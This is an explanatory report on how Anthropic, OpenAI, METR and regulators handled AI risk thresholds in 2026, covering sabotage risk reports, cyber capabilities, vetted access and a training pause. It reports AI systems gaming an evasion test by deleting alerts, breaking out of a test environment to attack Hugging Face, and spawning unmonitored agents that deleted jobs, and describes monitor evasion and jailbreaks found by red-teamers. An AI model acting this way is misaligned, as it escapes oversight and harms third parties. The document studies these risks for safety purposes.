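At first, eleven employees thought replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

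METR (2026) later found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold, though Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering a different question. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

The corrected figure is still weak evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered everything from 0% to 50%. An employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have counted toward ruling it out. METR also thought that following up only with employees who gave more worrying answers could bias the result. It had seen only summaries of those conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

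Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on his blog thezvi. He argued that a company has not ruled out a capability it merely considers unlikely, and that even a 10% chance that a model has the capability should count as crossing the threshold. He quoted Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, who thought the decision was "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". Mowshowitz nonetheless agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3, and found it plausible that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold but below it.

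The employees' comments support that reading better than the count does. Some thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and had seen it finish week-long tasks in less than a day with some help. But they found that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans and did not understand the organization's priorities. Anthropic found many real research tasks in its internal records that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

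Anthropic described its case for ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It did not know how far below the threshold the model was, and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross it.

### A sabotage report without a declared crossing

Anthropic compared its approach to the one it had taken with Opus 4 and biological weapons, but the formal decisions differed. This time it determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, admitted that the margin was unclear, and supplied the required document anyway. Since ASL-3 security was already in place, the practical result was close to that of a precautionary designation.

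Anthropic published the document only after launching Opus 4.6, though. Its own staff had used the model before the launch, and most of the sabotage the document examines would take place inside the company.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers eight ways Opus 4.6 could contribute to a later catastrophe. The model could do poor safety research generally, or undermine particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or manipulate decisions in major governments.

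The case against all eight depends on four claims:

1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with persistent dangerous goals.
2. Tests and monitoring found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests.
4. The model is not good enough at secret reasoning or long-term planning to do ambitious harm despite monitoring and security.

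For the first claim, Anthropic cites the lack of warning signs from similar models already in wide use. It also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 score the tasks from 0 to 100 on how much they might encourage power-seeking, and none scored above 18. Researchers who deliberately tried to train misaligned models also found it hard to produce one that consistently pursued a hidden goal.

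The first three claims work together, because a test that finds no problem is weak evidence if the model can fool the test. They are less convincing for a model that behaves dangerously only in rare situations, which the tests might not include. Anthropic relies on the fourth claim and on its own safeguards to limit that risk. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

When instructed to carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at avoiding notice. This weakened the case, and Anthropic found it concerning but did not think it undermined the other conclusions.

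### METR's agreement and reservations

METR read an unredacted version of the sabotage report and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall rating and found no flaw serious enough to overturn it. It agreed with the second and fourth claims and mostly agreed with the first, but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals.

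METR had two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognize tests and behave better during them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analyzing this problem in depth. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was the employee survey, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

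METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement does not cover the case as it stood at launch.

This problem was more serious in METR's second review, published in May. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* of February 2026 had rated the risk from automated R&D "very low". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

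METR also thought that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger of research accelerating enormously. That could happen even with humans choosing the direction of research, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

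### Later models and OpenAI's threshold

Anthropic had not declared a crossing by August 2026, but it had changed the threshold. Version 3 of its policy raised it from replacing a single entry-level researcher to replacing the company's whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic judged in April that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the new threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important evidence was that staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In June, Anthropic rated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, well below its human engineers, and METR's testing was consistent with that.

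The August risk report introduced an unreleased system called Model 2, which employees used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

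Anthropic now also rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It had built a new test in which a model must find the root cause of problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these scores understate the share of all such problems that the models can diagnose.

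Anthropic also believed that AI was accelerating its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress. That judgement is hard to check from outside because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

OpenAI's threshold depends on how much a model assists researchers, rather than whether it can replace them. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is High in AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, as High in this category. Anthropic's survey would have been more relevant to OpenAI's threshold than to Anthropic's own, since the median employee estimated that Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity by 100%.

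### Whether a report is a safeguard

A classifier blocks a dangerous answer before a customer can read it, and testers can measure how often it fails, whereas a sabotage report only describes the monitoring and security that provide the protection. Those can be weak even if the report is well argued. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

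Requiring a report is still reasonable for this kind of risk. A filter can look for instructions for making a virus, but sabotage may resemble an ordinary code change. To argue that sabotage is unlikely, a company has to work out where a model could do harm and whether anyone would notice. Publishing the argument lets others find mistakes, as METR did with the survey. It also reveals failures. In August, Anthropic disclosed that an employee's AI agent had started other agents that ran unmonitored on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and that staff noticed only after one of those agents deleted other jobs.

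The requirement would be stronger if Anthropic had to finish the report before using a model internally, and if an unfavorable conclusion had fixed consequences. Anthropic has moved toward the first condition by reviewing Model 2 before deploying it internally and starting with a limited deployment in places with better controls. However, the review was short and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. On the second condition, Mowshowitz notes that the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium" risk is not strictly defined. Anthropic could therefore raise its rating in August and continue to use Model 2 heavily without breaching any stated limit on that rating.

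## Cybersecurity thresholds and releases limited to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI could refuse whole classes of biology questions because few of their customers need the answers. Many more customers need help with computer security, and attackers and defenders often ask for the same work. In 2026, both companies therefore began to control who could use their models' strongest cyber abilities, as well as which requests the models would answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex widely in February but required frequent users of its riskier functions to prove their identity. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April. In June, the US government restricted newer models from both companies.

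### Why blocking requests can weaken security

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the flaws or to break into a system that runs the code, and the request could be worded the same way in either case.

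According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), defenders need some of the same techniques as attackers. They probe networks, adapt exploits and work with malware tools to check patches, respond to incidents and train staff. If a model refuses this work, defenders are left with weaker tools, while attackers can switch to a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI expected many capable models, including some with published weights, to be widely available soon.

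Developers cannot easily train a model to have only the defensive skills. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not specifically train the model to write exploits. That ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

Unlike a biological weakness, though, a software flaw can disappear quickly once the software's maker issues a patch and users install it. This is the main argument for giving defenders access first. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers became a standard defensive tool despite early worries that they would help attackers. The researchers expect language models to favor defenders eventually, but warn that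 attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

### OpenAI's first High designation in cybersecurity

OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

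OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company tested whether a model had reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required skill at finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill. A model had to pass all three to be designated High, but passing them did not prove that it had reached the threshold.

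GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, was the first to pass all three tests. Irregular, an AI security company, ran its own tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Exploit a planted flaw to find a hidden piece of text | Same level | Same level |
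| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete an attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | Carry out common types of attack | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research | Find flaws and develop exploits | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evasion | Get past monitoring and defenses | 52% | 53% |

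The Cyber Range results show the clearest improvement. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI told them the exact memory addresses to use. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks had weaker defenses and fewer distractions than real ones.

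The model also found ways around the tests. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it set off too many alerts, then found a key in a log file and used it to enter the alert system and delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed this route, the model failed the scenario.

The evidence of greater consistency was weak. OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, running 34 challenges three times each. A gain of three percentage points is therefore about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI did not publish the pass mark. The published capture-the-flag results are also hard to reconcile. The system card reports no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists scores of 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for the old one. Different scoring methods may explain this, since the system card counts a challenge as solved if the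 model succeeds in any of 12 attempts.

GPT-5.3-Codex had mixed results in Irregular's tests and solved none of the challenges in the hardest one, CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but designated it High because it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

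### Rerouting, identity checks and a delayed API

OpenAI sorted cybersecurity requests into three classes. Low-risk dual-use requests have a clear legitimate or educational purpose, and the model answers them fully. High-risk dual-use requests include complex exploits, autonomous searches for vulnerabilities and large-scale scanning. OpenAI trained the model to help with these only as much as it could without giving high-risk information. The model should refuse requests for harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware on other people's systems.

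A two-stage monitor, built like the one for biology, checks prompts and answers for the two most dangerous classes. When it flags a request, OpenAI may send the request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, instead of refusing it. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer.

False alarms were common on the difficult examples that OpenAI used to test the monitor's second stage. This stage caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. For users' prompts, the figures were 77.8% and 37.1%. OpenAI's biology monitor had done much better, with 64.7% of its flags correct. The test sets were different, but the gap is consistent with malicious and legitimate security work looking alike.

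OpenAI gave all logged-in users access to the model's advanced cyber functions by default. Those who often used the high-risk functions had to verify their identity through a new program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to keep access. The program supports work such as malware analysis and authorized attempts to break into a client's systems. OpenAI still monitors verified users and can remove them if they keep asking for harmful help. It also offered an invitation-only program for researchers who needed more capable or permissive models.

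At launch, paying ChatGPT customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex through Codex, OpenAI's coding service, but outside developers could not yet build products on it through the API. OpenAI said it was working to make API access safe. *How to Use GPT-5.3 Codex API* (Innocent, 2026) reported on February 25 that the API was available, so the delay lasted no more than 20 days.

Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the reasoning monitor. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. In the remaining hours, they looked for dangerous content that the monitor failed to block and found 132 confirmed examples. UK AISI developed a single-message universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 attempts per request.

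OpenAI decided to go ahead with the release despite these findings. It reasoned that jailbreaks were hard to discover, and that it could detect and act against people who used them and quickly fix any that became public. It also assumed that severe harm would come from long campaigns rather than single answers. That makes banning accounts more useful, particularly against a jailbreak that needs many tries. But OpenAI conceded that the large number of false alarms could delay its search for real attackers, which weakens the defense it relied on most.

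Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised OpenAI for treating the model as High when the company was unsure whether it qualified. He was less impressed with the safeguards, arguing that if testers had found six complete jailbreaks, there were many more to find. He thought OpenAI was essentially hoping that inconvenience and a shortage of skilled attackers would prevent serious incidents.

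### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with this launch. If the group was right, OpenAI also broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. On February 10, Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

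The complaint was about misalignment rather than misuse by hackers. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special protections once a model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before deployment.

OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required such a report.

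OpenAI said it had recently realized that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the protections only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

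OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can break into computers but cannot pursue a long plan is less likely to succeed at escaping or sabotaging research. However, OpenAI published the interpretation in the system card for the model it exempted. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in its rules before the release.

OpenAI might have needed the protections even under its own reading. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it. OpenAI had followed the same rule when it designated the model High in cybersecurity.

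Other evidence made the model's autonomy hard to dismiss. OpenAI's launch post described the model improving computer games over days with only generic prompts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Both results cast doubt on OpenAI's reliance on short tests, though neither shows that the model could carry out a long series of harmful actions unnoticed.

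California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had violated the law but doubted that fines in the millions of dollars would make a company delay a launch by even a day. He also noted that SB 53 gives companies an awkward incentive to adopt weaker frameworks, because making strong commitments and being honest about missing them exposes a company to penalties.

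The complaint resurfaced in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported no enforcement action over the February launch. She quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so the incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy in February. But it makes OpenAI's narrower reading of the rule a much weaker defense for later models.

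### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. To save effort, they first had Claude rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model started with the highest-ranked files, and each examined a different file so that they were less likely to find the same flaw. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important, and human experts reviewed the most serious ones before Anthropic informed the software's maintainers.

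One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine by sending it specially constructed network messages. The attack combined two programming errors with a quirk in how the system compared very large numbers. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen more findings.

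The model improved more at building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. In tests on about a thousand open-source projects, it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

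Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests the model could substantially help beginners, but Carlini and colleagues report it as an anecdote, without the control group that an uplift trial would have.

Some flaws were less dangerous. The researchers thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit, and the model could not produce a working exploit for another in software that runs virtual machines. Outsiders could not check most of the findings, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld their details. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later that it already had the evidence. Expert reviewers checked 198 reports and gave the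 same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. The company also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many companies depend on these groups' software, but the groups may have little money for security.

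*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for its limited release. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn individual flaws into usable pieces of an attack and then combine those pieces into a complete one. The company wanted defenders to start fixing important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available.

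Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision to impose this restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under version 3 of that policy, Anthropic had assessed the model for risks from biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic's decision can fairly be read both as restraint beyond what the rules required and as evidence that the rules missed the most urgent danger. The company acted on a risk for which it had no formal threshold and gave up ordinary sales of its best model. But because the decision was outside the policy, no rule determined when the restriction should end or whether it would apply to the next model of similar ability.

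The restriction also did not cover Anthropic's own staff, who began using the model on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Before deploying an early version widely inside the company, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. It had never held such a review before.

### General release with safeguards

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted customers to eventually be able to use models of this class safely. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable Claude Opus model.

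The general release came only about two months later, in June, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

Two months is a short head start for defenders. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a vulnerability and publishing its details, so in June many of the flaws it had reported in April could still have been unpatched. The public was therefore relying on Fable 5's safeguards as well as defenders' progress.

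By November, this reliance extended beyond the Fable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards removed, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7%. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Opus 5.5 was not limited to vetted users, so its safeguards were what kept the public from using cyber skills at least comparable to those of Mythos 5.1. Nine months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved no CyScenarioBench challenges, though Anthropic cautions that each company's scores come from different tasks.

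### Vetting people instead of blocking requests

OpenAI widened its program for vetted users a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that gave these users more freedom for defensive work. OpenAI planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, far more than the roughly 50 organizations in Anthropic's program. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

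| Model | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Advanced cyber functions by default, with monitoring and rerouting | Could keep using high-risk functions frequently |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No access | Access for defensive cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | Standard models only | More permissive model for defensive work |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Fable 5, with cyber and biology blocks | Mythos 5, with relevant blocks lifted |

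A larger program helps more defenders, especially independent researchers and small companies that a list of major technology firms would leave out. It also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain by fraud. An identity check can confirm who a person is but not what they intend to do. OpenAI acknowledged that its vetting would not be completely effective, that banned users might return under new names, and that an attacker might split a forbidden project into requests that look harmless.

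OpenAI later strengthened the checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must show government identification and, from September 1, 2026, sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device. The passkey prevents someone from taking over an account with only a stolen password. Members who do not comply return to the standard level of access.

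Both companies also moved from a single approved group to several tiers. OpenAI introduced two in August, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red, according to its *Changelog*. It limited both to approved defenders with explicit authorization for the systems they test. Anthropic created three tiers in October. Tiers let a company give a security team only the abilities it needs, but the company must judge many more applicants and types of work.

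### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

These companies had decided for themselves whom to trust with their models, but the US government overrode Anthropic's decision. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

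In notices to customers, Anthropic apologized that Mythos 5 was unavailable and later announced that the government had lifted the export controls and approved access for a set of US organizations. The model had already been restricted to vetted partners, but this did not protect the company from government intervention. The government also defined the approved group partly by country, whereas Anthropic had recently been expanding its program abroad.

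The June withdrawal did not depend on Anthropic finding that its model had crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic could not end it by deciding that its safeguards were sufficient. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless considers the result a licensing system in practice.

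Government control addresses one weakness of the companies' policies, since the official who can stop a release does not profit from it. But outsiders cannot judge whether such decisions are sound without knowing the criteria. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration would not release information about its framework. The companies' policies are often vague, but the public can read them and accuse a company of breaking them, as the Midas Project did.

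## OpenAI's Astra: a partial pause, then release

The June 2026 restrictions limited who could use finished models. With its next model, Astra, OpenAI also restricted its own work while the model was still in development. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, which no OpenAI model had reached before. OpenAI stopped part of the work in August, restarted its largest training run on August 28, and released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra.

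### What counts as Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates that a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. A model meets the first if, working alone, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened systems have extra defenses against attack). It meets the second if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

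A model that can do these things without guidance could cause harm even if no customer ever used it. It could go beyond its instructions and do damage from inside the company's own test systems, or a thief could copy it and use it at once. Account bans and filters on customers' requests do little about either danger, so OpenAI requires safeguards at this level "irrespective of deployment plans".

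OpenAI had seen an example of the first danger in July, when its agents broke out of a test environment during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym and compromised systems at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI had turned off the production safeguards, which apply when customers use its models, for the test. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

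*OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that researchers took about a week to discover the breach. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had tools that could have detected what the agents intended, but it had underestimated the system and had not used them in this evaluation. Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI had not treated the models that were involved as Critical, so this kind of harm can occur below that threshold.

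### From August 7 to September 3

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a continuing hold on its largest planned run |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
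| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, with wider access over the following days |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of August 6, after several days of evaluations, and published it the next day. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), an official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

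The pause was partial from the start. Work that already met the new requirements continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

OpenAI's longest hold was on a run for future versions of Astra, so it probably slowed later models more than it slowed the model released in September. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

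OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. It had not announced a launch date before then, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

### Two causes of the slowdown

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. It stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Immediately after the incident, it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. None of these measures depended on Astra's performance in a capability test.

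The Critical threshold also led OpenAI to stop the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and to apply its strictest security to everything involving Astra. It had already decided to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. After August 7, it monitored every use of Astra with tools.

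When OpenAI disclosed the hold on the largest run, it cited a combination of the incident, the preliminary evidence about Astra and the speed of its internal research.

OpenAI's staff have given other explanations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Sam Altman said that no single event had been decisive, and pointed to a series of research observations, including "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. Emmanuel Marill, OpenAI's head in Europe, told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that the company had stopped training Astra for two weeks when it saw that the model's alignment was imperfect, according to News.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* (2026).

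These accounts can all be true, since an agent's attack on another company's servers is evidence of misalignment. But none of them gives the threshold as the cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, and a model can be misaligned without reaching any of them.

A threshold lets a company pause at a point it chose in advance, which can be before anyone is harmed, rather than after an incident has caused harm and somebody has noticed. On August 7, the threshold worked as its designers intended, because a preliminary test result was enough for OpenAI to stop work within a day.

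It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have acted as firmly without the July incident. The company was already rebuilding its research security by then. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The framework therefore deserves credit for the extra restrictions on Astra and for requiring them before release, but not for the two-week pause, which OpenAI could have ordered without a written policy. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. Its framework called for a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI announced its new controls on the same day as its warning, when it still described Critical only as a possibility.

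### The evidence that Astra was Critical

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's score may be too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from training.

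OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The tests closest to the definition used real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

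Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

That result does not fit easily with a definition that requires exploits for many hardened systems. Irregular may use "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI uses "hardened". But OpenAI describes only two targets in its published expert tests, and it reached its conclusion by weighing all the evidence together. A less cautious company could have argued that Astra was only High.

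### Conditions for resuming work

OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model. It redesigned its networks so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network, and it encrypted saved copies of Astra. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total for either.

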